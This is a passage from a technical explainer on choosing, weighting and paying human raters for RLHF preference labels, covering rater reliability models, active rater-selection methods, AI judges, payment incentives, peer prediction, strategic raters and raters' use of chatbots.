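When two answers' scores differ by 1, the rater with β = 10 picks the lower-scoring answer about once in 22,000 labels. If the developer buys 100 labels from this rater, the labels will almost certainly all be the same, so the developer can't tell whether the gap is 1 or 5. With 100 labels from the rater with β = 2.4, the developer can estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.15. At a gap of 0.2, however, the rater with β = 10 is by far the most informative.

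For any gap, the information is highest when βd is about 2.4, where the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time. Raters on real preference data are probably below that level on most comparisons. *Active teacher selection for reward learning*, by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, cites three RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If two equally reliable raters disagree that often, each picks the higher-scoring answer roughly 75% to 87% of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats all disagreement as error and ignores the mix of close and obvious comparisons.

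If a rater is right 82% of the time on a certain kind of comparison, a sharper rater would be more informative unless they were more than 2.4 times as sharp. The crowdsourcing rule therefore still works for most close comparisons. It fails on obvious ones, but a developer may not want to buy labels for those.

The table also shows how much more a developer should pay for a more reliable rater. A label from the rater with β = 2.4 is worth 5.5 labels from the rater with β = 1 when the gap is 0.2, but only 2.2 when the gap is 1. If the more reliable rater charges four times as much per label, the developer should use them only for the comparison with a gap of 0.2.

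### Choosing less sharp raters on purpose

Barnett and colleagues built a method that chooses the rater automatically. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible scores and repeats these steps:

1. It draws two items at random.
2. For each rater, it works out how accurate its estimates would be after each of the two possible answers.
3. It averages the two results, weighting them by how likely each answer is.
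4. It asks the rater with the best average, and updates its estimates using the answer.

The method was tested on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had a score based on its cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it catered for vegans, and the method had to learn how much each of these mattered. There were 21 simulated raters, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the method learned more accurately than always asking the most reliable rater (β = 4), always asking a rater with β = 1, or asking a random rater each time.

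The method started with reliable raters and moved to less reliable ones. When it was unclear which restaurant was better, a reliable rater could quickly resolve the question. Once the better restaurant was fairly certain, a rater who sometimes made mistakes could provide more information about how much better it was.

However, the simulation suited this approach. With the ranges Barnett and colleagues used, the scores of two random restaurants typically differ by around 20 points. At that gap, even a rater with β = 0.2 picks the better restaurant 98% of the time. Most questions were therefore so easy that sharp raters had almost no advantage, which isn't true of preference data where raters disagree on a quarter or more of comparisons. The method was also given every rater's β in advance, and all the raters had the same taste in restaurants.

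### Why carelessness never helps

The argument for using less sharp raters depends on their making more errors when the two answers are close in quality. It doesn't hold when a careless rater chooses at random, because the choice is then unrelated to the quality of the answers.

Let p be the chance that a careful rater picks answer A. A rater with care rate η picks A with probability P = ηp + (1 − η)/2, and the information that one label gives about p is

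$$\frac{\eta^2}{P(1-P)}=\frac{4\eta^2}{1-\eta^2(2p-1)^2}$$

A more careful rater is always more informative, because raising η increases the numerator of the second fraction and never increases the denominator. When p is 73%, one label from a fully careful rater gives as much information as 1.7 labels from a rater who is careful 80% of the time, and when p is 95%, it gives as much as 4.

Under both models, the more reliable rater should get the closer comparison. Suppose a developer has two comparisons, with gaps of 0.2 and 1, and two raters, with β of 10 and 2.4. Giving the closer comparison to the rater with the higher β yields 10.9 units of information in total, while the reverse yields 1.4. Likewise, if one rater is always careful and the other is careful 80% of the time, it is better to give the first a toss-up and the second a comparison with a 95% favourite. In the crowdsourcing experiments,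 Ho and Vaughan's method also kept its best workers for hard tasks, though for a different reason.

A developer who mistakes carelessness for a lack of sharpness can badly misjudge the gap between two answers' scores. The sharp but often careless rater in the earlier example picked the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time at gaps of both 2 and 4. A developer who explained all the errors by a low β would conclude that the two gaps were the same size. Before using a rater's mistakes to measure gaps, the developer should check that the rater almost never gets obvious comparisons wrong.

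### When sharpness is unknown or only the order matters

Doubling every score and halving every β predicts the same choices, so labels can't show the absolute size of a gap. They can show the ratio of two gaps if the rater is equally sharp on both comparisons. If the same rater picks the better answer 73% of the time on one pair and 88% on another, the second gap is twice as large whatever β is.

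To combine labels from different raters, the developer needs to know how sharp they are relative to each other, which Freedman and colleagues estimate by having all of them judge the same pair. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing raters altogether. Their system trains a program to play simple games or control a simulated patient's blood glucose:

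1. After each round, it finds the actions whose quality it is least sure about.
2. Simulated trainers label each of these actions as right or wrong.
3. It estimates how consistent each trainer is from the labels collected so far, and weights their labels accordingly.

In preliminary results, learning was faster in most tasks when the system asked about uncertain actions. This approach needs no initial reliability estimates, but the developer has to pay for labels from poor trainers as well as good ones.

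If a developer has only a rough idea of β, choosing the rater with the highest β seems safer. At a gap of 0.2, choosing the rater with β = 2.4 over the one with β = 10 loses about 9 units of information, while choosing the rater with β = 10 at a gap of 1 loses less than half a unit.

Developers also have less reason to prefer less sharp raters when only the order of the answers matters. In best-of-N, for example, a developer uses a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model, and doubling all the scores doesn't change which answer is picked. At a gap of 1, one label from the rater with β = 10 almost always gives the right order, while a developer would need a majority vote of 11 labels from the rater with β = 1 to be right 95% of the time.

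The sizes of the gaps between scores can still matter indirectly, because a reward model has to score answers that no rater has compared. Suppose raters prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones and short answers to long ones. To rank a long, accurate answer against a short, inaccurate one, the model has to learn which preference is stronger. Gap sizes matter more directly in reinforcement learning, which weighs a higher score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

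### Deciding whether to ask at all

Barnett and colleagues' method plans only one question ahead and doesn't account for what raters charge. Freedman and colleagues' Active Teacher Selection (ATS) plans further ahead and also determines when asking any rater is worth the cost.

The main example is a program that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. Papers come in three types: application, benchmark and theory. In one version, their relevance to the student is 8, 5 and 1 respectively, but the program isn't given these values. Each conference has a different mix of papers. Each day, the program either recommends a conference, from which the student reads one paper, or asks one of three professors to compare two types. The student doesn't read a paper on days when the program asks a professor.

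Here, knowing the order of the three paper types by relevance isn't enough. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference would be better even though the order of the types hadn't changed.

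ATS works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of probabilities for how relevant each type of paper is and what mix each conference has.
2. For each possible action, whether recommending a conference or asking a particular professor, it simulates many ways in which the following days could go.
3. It takes the action with the best average result, counting later benefits a little less than earlier ones.
4. It updates the probabilities using the paper that the student got or the professor's answer.

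Freedman and colleagues ran this experiment 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, for 1,000 steps each time. ATS earned more than programs that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stuck with the conference that looked best. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when the professor was picked at random, in which case it recommended all the conferences about equally often.

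The professors differed far more than paid raters are likely to. Their β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random, and the second is right only 52% of the time even when comparing the most and least relevant types. A professor chosen at random was therefore almost useless two times out of three, and a developer could have discovered this with a few gold questions. The programs with fixed exploration periods also estimated relevance from the middle professor's answers alone, which put them at a further disadvantage.

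A rater can be too noisy for their mistakes to be of practical use. By the information formula, it would take about 40,000 of the middle professor's answers to estimate a gap with a standard error of 1, although Freedman and colleagues suggest that the program will sometimes learn more from this professor than from the sharp one.

Freedman and colleagues also tested ATS with real prices, in a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines where a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a laboratory test ($62) took the place of the professors. ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests. A program that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average because it saved the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine. A developer who counted only short-term costs would make the same mistake by not paying for raters.

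ATS keeps track of every combination of possible values, which is feasible for three types of paper but not for a neural network that scores text. Freedman and colleagues suggest that approximate methods could extend it to such models. They also warn that estimates of β may vary with seniority, education or cultural background. If so, the system could end up rarely asking some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions.

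### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the comparisons as well as the raters. To make this manageable, they keep the language model fixed and learn only the weights of a final layer. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers called features, and the reward model's score is the weighted sum of these features.

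Write z for the difference between the two answers' features. A matrix H records how much information the labels so far give about each combination of weights. One more label adds β²s(1 − s)zzᵀ to it. The method then works like this:

1. It starts with a small set of labels and estimates the weights.
2. It considers every available comparison with every rater, and calculates how much the label would increase the determinant of H. A larger determinant means that the region of plausible weights is smaller.
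3. It sends the best comparison to the best rater for it.
4. It re-estimates the weights from all the labels, taking each rater's β into account, and returns to the second step until the budget runs out.

Calculating a determinant for every pair would be slow, but the best pair is simply the one that maximises

$$\beta^2 s(1-s)\times z^\top H^{-1}z$$

The left-hand factor is the information in one label, as before. The right-hand factor is large when the two answers differ in ways that earlier labels didn't cover well. This factor is the same for every rater, so the choice of rater for a given comparison depends only on β²s(1 − s).

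Liu, Shi and Sun prove from this formula that the sharpest rater isn't always the most informative. They conclude that a developer shouldn't send legal questions only to lawyers, because people from other fields can have useful insights. That conclusion goes further than the proof, which assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores. Within the model, a non-lawyer differs from a lawyer only by making more mistakes, not by having a different perspective. There may be good reasons to ask non-lawyers about legal answers, such as to check that they can understand them, but the formula doesn't cover those.

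Choosing which comparisons to ask about also reduces the need for less sharp raters. If a comparison is too obvious for a sharp rater's answer to be informative, the system can often give that rater one where the options are closer in quality.

The main simulation had 10,000 possible comparisons on five kinds of question, and 20 raters whose β for each kind was a random number between 0 and 2. Each method used 1,000 labels. The error is the average distance between the estimated and true weights.

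| What the method chose | Error |
|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 1.25 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 |
| Rater only | 2.16 |
| Neither (both random) | 3.30 |

Choosing comparisons alone achieved almost 90% of the total improvement. Choosing raters as well reduced the remaining error by about 16%, a useful but much smaller gain. The errors were still large. Each of the five true weights was 0.5 or −0.5, so setting them all to zero would have given an error of 1.12, lower than any method's. But a reward model with zero weights couldn't rank any answers, and Liu, Shi and Sun's estimates did lead to better choices as the number of labels grew.

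This simulation doesn't show whether less sharp raters are useful. The two options in a comparison usually differed by only about a quarter of a point, and no rater's β was above 2, so the sharpest rater was nearly always the most informative. A method that always asked the sharpest rater would probably have chosen raters about as well, but none of the rival methods did this.

Liu, Shi and Sun also got better results when β ranged from 0 to 3 than from 0 to 1, which they attribute to having more varied raters to choose from. But the wider range also triples the average β, so the test doesn't show whether the improvement came from more varied raters or better ones. In another test, they added random errors of up to 3 to the β values used for choosing pairs, and the method remained stable. All of these errors were upward, so it is unclear what would happen if the method underestimated some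 of the best raters.

Choosing one pair at a time is slow. One simulation took about 1,000 seconds this way, 28 seconds when the method picked 50 pairs at a time, and 18 seconds with 100. A company with many raters would need batches anyway, because it can't retrain after every answer. But the method ranks each pair separately, so it can fill a batch with near-duplicates.

### Results on real preferences

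The test most relevant to a developer used the PRISM dataset. Liu, Shi and Sun turned participants' scores into 42,306 comparisons, each with a preferred answer. They sorted the participants into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, so the method chose a group of raters rather than an individual. Each method could use 5,000 labels.

To see whether the resulting reward models led to better choices, they had each one pick the best of the two to four answers that a participant had scored. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that participants had given to the chosen answers.

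| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater group | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Rater group only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (both random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both comparisons and rater groups beat random choice by 1.0 points with batches of 50 and by 0.5 points with batches of 100. Liu, Shi and Sun report that both differences are statistically significant over 20 runs. Choosing only rater groups did 0.6 points better than random choice with batches of 50 and 0.2 points worse with batches of 100. Choosing only comparisons did worse than random choice at both batch sizes, although it had produced most of the gain in the simulation.

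The random method's results changed by 0.6 points between the two columns. Batch size shouldn't affect a method that chooses everything at random, so this difference is probably due to chance. It is about as large as the effects the test was meant to measure, so it is hard to conclude anything from the table about choosing raters.

On the AlpacaEval sections of RewardBench, an outside collection of tests for reward models, the full method beat random choice by 4 to 13 percentage points. Its gains on coding questions were mostly 1 to 5 points. Choosing rater groups without the rest of the method usually helped on AlpacaEval, but it did worse than random choice in 9 of the 12 coding results.

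There is also a basic problem with using PRISM for this test. Each participant scored answers in their own conversations, so each comparison has a label from only one group. If the method wanted a different group to judge it, no label existed. Liu, Shi and Sun don't explain what they did in these cases. There are a few possibilities, each with different consequences:

- They may have allowed only pairs that really occurred. The method then couldn't choose a rater for a given comparison, because choosing the comparison also fixed the group.
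- They may have used the original label as if the chosen group had given it. Changing the rater would then change only the β attached to the label.
- They may have generated the missing labels from their own model of the raters. The test would then be partly a simulation in which the model's assumptions are true.

None of these shows what would happen if a developer actually sent the comparison to someone else. The 5,000 labels also don't appear to include the ones used to estimate β, which a developer with no existing labels would have to buy.

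In tests on two other datasets, Anthropic's and UltraFeedback, Liu, Shi and Sun avoided missing labels by using three language models as the raters, which can label any comparison on request. The full method again did best, but three language models are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. A better test would collect many people's judgments of the same few thousand comparisons, then replay different assignment methods on the stored labels, as Fan and colleagues did for iCrowd.

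The method may also work less well when a developer trains the whole reward model rather than just its last layer. In their 2026 survey, Liu, Shi and Sun say that such methods often rely on local approximations, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

### Matching raters to subjects

Cai and Li point out that as more people use language models, prompts become more varied and may cover topics that hired raters don't know. A single β for each rater then isn't enough.

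Liu, Shi and Sun allow for this by giving each rater a separate β for each topic. The method is otherwise unchanged, so Ana's β for tax is used when choosing a rater for a tax question. Barnett and colleagues assume that a rater is equally reliable on every topic, but suggest topic-specific values as an improvement.

Getting enough data is difficult. With 14 groups and 22 topics, Liu, Shi and Sun had to estimate 308 values of β from about 34,000 training comparisons, an average of 110 per value. If a group had a true β of 1 on every topic and all the score gaps were 1, an estimate from 110 labels would have a standard error of about 0.2, even if the developer knew the gaps exactly. On the topic with the highest estimate, the group would appear about 40% sharper than it really is, purely by chance.

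Estimating β for individuals would be harder still, since PRISM has 1,500 participants. A developer could use broader topics, or shrink each topic's estimate towards the rater's overall average. Credentials can also help. Assuming that an accountant knows more than average about tax is probably better than waiting for a hundred tax labels, as long as the developer checks the assumption on some questions with known answers.

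Experts shouldn't be the only judges of how clear a tax answer is or how reassuring a medical one is. For tax answers, a developer who cares about both accuracy and clarity could ask an accountant which answer is more accurate and ask ordinary users which is easier to follow.

### Sending comparisons to people or AI judges

An AI judge can also serve as a rater, and it costs very little. If its errors were random, it would nearly always be the best choice under the information formula. At a gap of 0.2, one label from a person with β = 2.4 provides as much information as 5.5 labels from a judge with β = 1, but the person's label usually costs far more than 5.5 times as much as one of the judge's.

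However, not all of an AI judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge scores answers with bulleted lists half a point higher than people do. More labels from the same judge will never remove that error. With about 16 labels on a close comparison from a person with β = 1, the developer can estimate the gap with a standard error of half a point, and more human labels will reduce the error further. It therefore makes sense to use people where AI judges are likely to share a bias, and AI judges where people have already confirmed that the judges do well.

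Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, divide the work roughly in this way. They started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and trained reward models on the 26 million that remained after checking. In the first stage, which covered about a million comparisons over eight rounds, the process was as follows:

1. People carefully labelled a small, varied set of comparisons. They could use search engines and AI assistants, and had to use a search engine to check facts, but the final decision was theirs.
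2. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from AI judges, and tested it on the human labels.
3. For each human-labelled comparison, they looked for similar unlabelled ones. They took eight if the reward model had got the original wrong. If it had been right with probability p, they took 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a correct prediction at 60% led to four more comparisons and one at 90% to just one.
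4. Several AI models labelled these new comparisons. Each prompt included similar comparisons with human labels as examples, and the researchers combined the models' answers to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

In the second stage, the researchers used no new human labels. They kept existing labels when the reward model's confidence in them was high enough, and sorted through the rest using AI judges and a reward model trained only on human-checked labels.

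Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. When they removed parts of the process, they found that both the human labels and the human examples given to the AI judges were important.

The system looks for comparisons on which the reward model is weak and sends them to AI judges. It doesn't estimate whether a person or an AI would judge a given comparison more reliably, so it still doesn't test routing each comparison to the better judge. Its success shows that a fairly small number of careful human labels can guide a very large number of AI labels, but not that the researchers picked the best comparisons for people to judge.

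When an AI model records each comparison's task category, how objective the preference is and how controversial it is before labelling, a developer could use this information to choose between human and AI raters. The developer could have people and AI judges both label a random sample from each category, then keep buying human labels for the categories where the two disagree most.

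## How raters respond to being scored and assigned work

Ben can decide each morning how carefully to read, but the methods for choosing raters treat sharpness or care rate as a fixed trait that the developer only has to estimate. How carefully he reads probably depends on how the developer pays him, whether anyone checks his labels, and how much work he gets if he does badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracting practices also affect who does the rating.

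Assigning work by reliability strengthens these incentives. When work depends on scores, raters have a reason to raise their scores in the easiest way they can find, which may not be careful reading.

### Pay, choice and the risk of losing work

A rater paid $1 per comparison makes $10 an hour by spending six minutes on each one, and $60 by skimming each in a minute. An hourly wage removes the reward for skimming, but the rater can then work slowly for the same money. Neither arrangement rewards care unless someone checks the labels. This is an inference from arithmetic, since the crowdsourcing experiments didn't compare hourly pay with pay per task. Some researchers combine the two. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) aimed to pay workers on Prolific $12 an hour, and raised the payment if the work took longer than estimated.

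Under pull assignment, Ana can pick comparisons that interest her, and she may well read those more carefully, but she can also pick the shortest ones. The evidence on self-selection is mixed. Pick-A-Crowd got better answers overall by matching questions to workers' interests, but workers who chose freely took cricket questions they couldn't answer. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether interested workers tried harder.

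Pull assignment also lets raters decline work, at least in principle. Mechanical Turk workers set their own hours and didn't have to accept any task. But in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the site as a full-time job after an illness, and rejects the suggestion that workers simply chose to accept low pay: "I had no meaningful choice." This is one worker's testimony, but it is a good reason not to assume that raters turn down tasks they can't do well.

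Under push assignment, the developer's rules determine what happens to a rater who declines a comparison. If a rater can return a question about Portuguese inheritance law without penalty, the developer learns that she doesn't know the subject. If returning it lowers her priority for future work, she will probably guess. A specialist may also have to wait for suitable comparisons, and under per-task pay she isn't paid for that time. These effects are plausible, but they are inferences.

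There is better evidence that raters can lose work after a poor record. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* admitted only workers with approval ratings of at least 95%, and Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, required more than 98%. Someone with 100 approved jobs and three rejected ones has a rating of 97.1%, which is too low for the second study. To qualify, they would need 48 more approvals in a row from requesters who accept lower ratings.

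A system that assigns comparisons by score could make it even harder for a rater to recover from a low one. If Ben's score falls because of a bad week and the system stops sending him work, he produces no new labels that could raise it. iCrowd gave test tasks to workers it had no better use for, and the same practice would give Ben a chance to raise his score. Fear of a low score could also lead raters to label less honestly, because a rater who expects the developer to check their labels against the majority has a reason to hide an unusual taste.

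Good raters face a different problem if the system saves them for hard comparisons, as Ho and Vaughan's method does with its best workers. Suppose every comparison pays $1, and Ana's tax comparisons take eight minutes while Ben's limericks take two. Ana earns $7.50 an hour and Ben earns $30, because Ana did well on the test questions. She could raise her hourly pay by deliberately getting a few tax questions wrong. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good performance brings harder targets. The studies discussed here don't show it among preference raters, but it would be easy to avoid by pricing each comparison according to how long it normally takes.

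### Paying for care when only some labels are checked

Liu, Wang and colleagues study payment with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for work that it can't fully observe. The developer is the principal and the rater is the agent. They act in this order:

1. The developer announces how pay will depend on n checked labels. The checks can be repeated comparisons or comparisons that an expert also judges.
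2. The rater accepts or refuses the job. A rater who accepts chooses a care rate η.
3. The developer sees the results of the n checks, but not η itself, and pays accordingly.

If w is the pay, the rater wants to maximise the average value of

$$G(w)-E(\eta)$$

where G is the value of the money to the rater and E is the cost of the effort. The developer wants to maximise the average value of μ(η) − w, where μ is what the labels are worth. Each extra dollar adds less to G than the one before, so the rater dislikes risk and would choose a certain $100 over an even chance of $50 or $150. If pay depends partly on luck, the developer has to offer more on average to get the same person to accept.

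To measure how much worse a developer does when it sees only the checks, we can compare it with an ideal developer that can see η and pay a fixed sum for the level of care it wants. That level is usually below 100%, because the last few points of care take more effort than they are worth. The formulas in Liu, Wang and colleagues' main numerical example give a level of about 94%.

One option is a pass-or-fail bonus. Suppose the developer uses gold questions that a careful rater always gets right, and wants Ben to judge 90% of his comparisons carefully. He will then get 95% of the gold questions right on average. Suppose also that, at this level, one more percentage point of care takes effort he values at 1% of the bonus. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of about 90%, Ben would choose the level of care the developer wants, but would miss the bonus through bad luck nearly 2% of the time.

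If the developer quadruples the checks to 400 and Ben stays equally careful, he will almost never miss the bonus through bad luck. But his margin is then so wide that he can let his care rate fall to about 87%. To prevent this, the developer has to raise the pass mark to about 92%, which brings back some of the risk. Ben then misses the bonus a little under 1% of the time, so quadrupling the checks only roughly halves his risk.

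A pass-or-fail bonus rewards extra care only near the pass mark, because raters far below it have little hope of passing and those far above it have little to gain. A rater adds care until a bit more would hardly improve the chance of passing, so some risk of failure always remains. A more accurate test lets the rater aim closer to the pass mark, which offsets much of the benefit of the added accuracy.

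With pay proportional to the score, each correct answer is worth the same amount whether Ben gets 60 or 96 right. His reward for extra care doesn't fade as he improves, and luck averages out as the number of checks grows. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between what the developer gets and the ideal shrinks at these rates:

$$\text{pass-or-fail bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\qquad\qquad \text{proportional pay: } \frac{1}{n}$$

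Going from 100 to 400 checks divides the first expression by about 2.3 and the second by 4. No payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate. These rates omit constant factors and describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show which scheme is better for a rater with only a dozen checks.

The result also depends on raters being able to relax a little without giving up, and on their disliking risk. Both are presumably true of real raters. If Ben could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, such as reading everything or choosing at random, the gap under a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially as the developer checked more labels. If raters didn't mind risk, proportional pay would close the gap completely, however few labels the developer checked.

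Under proportional pay, making each check twice as informative about η halves the gap, just as doubling the number of checks would. The doubt about repeated comparisons therefore matters. If careful raters change their minds as often as the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did (δ = 0.64 instead of 0.02), the developer would need about 43 times as many repeats to get equally close to the ideal at a care rate of 94%.

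These results are all theoretical, with calibrated examples. The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues paid a bonus for answering gold questions correctly, but every participant could earn it, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

The theory suggests reducing a rater's share of the work gradually as their score falls, instead of giving no more work to raters below some score. Such a cutoff is effectively a pass-or-fail bonus, with future income as the bonus. If the argument carries over, a gradual reduction would give raters a steadier incentive. It would also do less damage to a rater whose score was low by chance.

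### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

When no answer key exists, a developer might pay raters for matching each other. Suppose 70% of raters prefer short condolence letters and Ana prefers long ones. If she earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen rater who answers honestly, she gets it 30% of the time by choosing the long letter and 70% of the time by choosing the short one. She earns more by reporting what she thinks most raters prefer. If everyone reasons this way, the labels agree perfectly and the developer learns only what raters believe the majority prefers.

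If raters all know that everyone else picks the longer answer, each can earn the full bonus by doing the same, without reading either answer. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models an extreme version of this, in which the developer uses the median of the raters' answers and each rater wants to supply the median. In the model, the answers converge on a single arbitrary value that may match nobody's opinion.

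Peer prediction tries to avoid this with payment rules that score a rater's answer against other people's answers, designed so that honest answers earn the most on average if the others are honest too. Most earlier versions for raters who do several tasks require the tasks to be interchangeable before anyone answers them. Comparisons don't meet this requirement, because someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z is more likely to prefer X to Z.

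Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn that relationship into a payment rule. Suppose there are three condolence letters, X, Y and Z:

1. Ana compares X with Y.
2. Ben compares Z with Y.
3. Cara compares Z with X.

If Ana honestly prefers X to Y, she has some reason to think that other people do too. Letter Z is then more likely to beat Y than to beat X. Write s = 1 if a rater picks the letter named first in their comparison, and s = −1 otherwise. Ana's payment is

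$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}}-s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Cara}}$$

If Ana picks X, she earns 2 units when Ben picks Z and Cara picks X, loses 2 when Ben picks Y and Cara picks Z, and gets nothing otherwise. If she picks Y, the gains and losses are reversed. The developer can add a fixed amount so that nobody owes money.

If all three always click the letter named first, Ana gets 1 − 1 = 0. If Ben and Cara flip coins, she also gets 0 on average. A plain agreement bonus would pay out every time in the first case and half the time in the second. Under the assumptions of *Carrot and Stick*, honest raters earn a positive amount on average, and they could not earn more by all switching to the same other strategy.

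The rule restricts which comparisons the developer can assign. For every comparison, other raters must judge a third answer against both of the original two. A developer can always add the missing comparisons to a list chosen for training, but this may make the list up to six times as long. The extra labels can still be used for training, though they may not be the most informative ones to buy.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payments on existing data in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, over 75% of people would have received a positive payment, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. The main test used a fairly uniform group of women aged 30 to 49, mostly raised in the same parts of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. The payments still worked in further tests with less strict selection criteria. Nobody received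 money under the rule, so the tests don't show how people would respond to it.

Peer prediction doesn't solve the problem of minority tastes. Suppose letter X is short, Z is medium and Y is long, and 70% of raters always pick the shorter letter while the other 30% always pick the longer one. If Ana likes long letters and honestly picks Y over X, she loses 0.8 units on average, whereas she would gain 0.8 by picking X. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that their method may break down when preferences are highly polarised, because it assumes that raters are alike before they see the items. The developer could pay Ana according to the answers of people who share her taste, but would first have to know who they are.

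The usual guarantees also cover only average pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that these rules assume a rater's satisfaction rises linearly with the score, which isn't true if the developer converts the score into a pass-or-fail bonus or a cutoff for future work. They propose a stronger condition, under which honest raters have the best chance of reaching any given score, and find that no existing method naturally meets it without strong assumptions. Their new method does so for questions with two possible answers. A developer who wants to combine peer prediction with cutoffs should probably start with that method.

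### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters may care more about what the model learns than about a bonus. A rater with strong political views could pick answers that favour one party, even when they are badly written, to try to influence millions of later conversations.

Hao and Duan ask how a developer should weight raters who want influence. In their model, each rater reports a probability that answer A is better, and the developer later observes which answer its customers preferred. A rater's weight w is then updated to

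$$w\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_j-y_j)^2\right)$$

Here m is the number of comparisons in the round, p̂ is the reported probability, y is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast weights change.

Squaring the error penalizes exaggeration. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A. If he reports 70%, his average squared error is 0.21. If he reports 100% to push the result toward A, the average rises to 0.30 and he loses influence in later rounds. With five raters and 100 rounds, the formula for α gives about 0.12. A rater with an average squared error of 0.10 then ends up with about six times the weight of someone who always reports 50%.

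Hao and Duan prove that raters do best by answering honestly under this rule and that, over time, the weighted average does about as well as the most accurate rater. Simple averaging doesn't achieve this because it weights all raters equally, however accurate they are, and the median fails for the reason given earlier. Their simulations used randomly generated preferences, so the results don't show how real people would behave.

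Honest reporting also depends on raters believing that customers share their preferences. If Ana likes long letters but knows that most customers don't, she keeps more influence by predicting the customers' choice. A developer who wants to please the average customer may accept this, but Ana is then predicting other people's preferences instead of reporting her own. The rule also requires raters to report probabilities, while most comparisons record only a click.

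Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that raters care about the final model, not about the weight given to their ratings. They prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with everyone else. That rater pulls the model towards what they do care about by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including them, really cares about.

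With k raters, any method that removes every incentive to misreport can give them as little as 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which says that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can suit the rest of the group very badly.

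As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median on each feature, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Under extra assumptions, the incentive to misreport becomes small as each rater supplies more labels. But the guarantee is weaker for a rater whose comparisons cover only a narrow range of differences between answers. This conflicts with specialised assignment, because a rater who sees only tax questions reveals little about their other preferences.

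Neither work shows that paid raters do this. The proofs concern worst cases, and in ordinary training one dishonest person among hundreds of randomly assigned raters would normally have little effect. Pull assignment makes steering easier because raters can look for the topics they want to influence. Assignment by reliability could also make it easier if it sent nearly all comparisons on a political topic to a few raters with high scores. Limiting any one rater's share of a topic would reduce the risk.

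### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

Rater use of chatbots is much better documented, although the measurements come from written answers, not comparisons. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 participants on two platforms about drones and privacy. They looked for signs, especially copying and pasting, that a chatbot had helped write at least one answer. In the ordinary version of the survey, they flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

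Everyone in the study had an approval rating above 98%, so the usual approval-rating filter did not prevent chatbot use on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm the flagged cases or distinguish people who had a chatbot write the whole answer from those who used it to fix their grammar. But these limitations can't easily explain such a large difference between the platforms.

Simple measures against chatbot use had modest results. Xu and Malkin found no chatbot use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid AI, but use on Prolific was already so low that the drop could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

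Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using chatbots. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. These figures count researchers who noticed at least one case, so they don't show what share of workers use chatbots.

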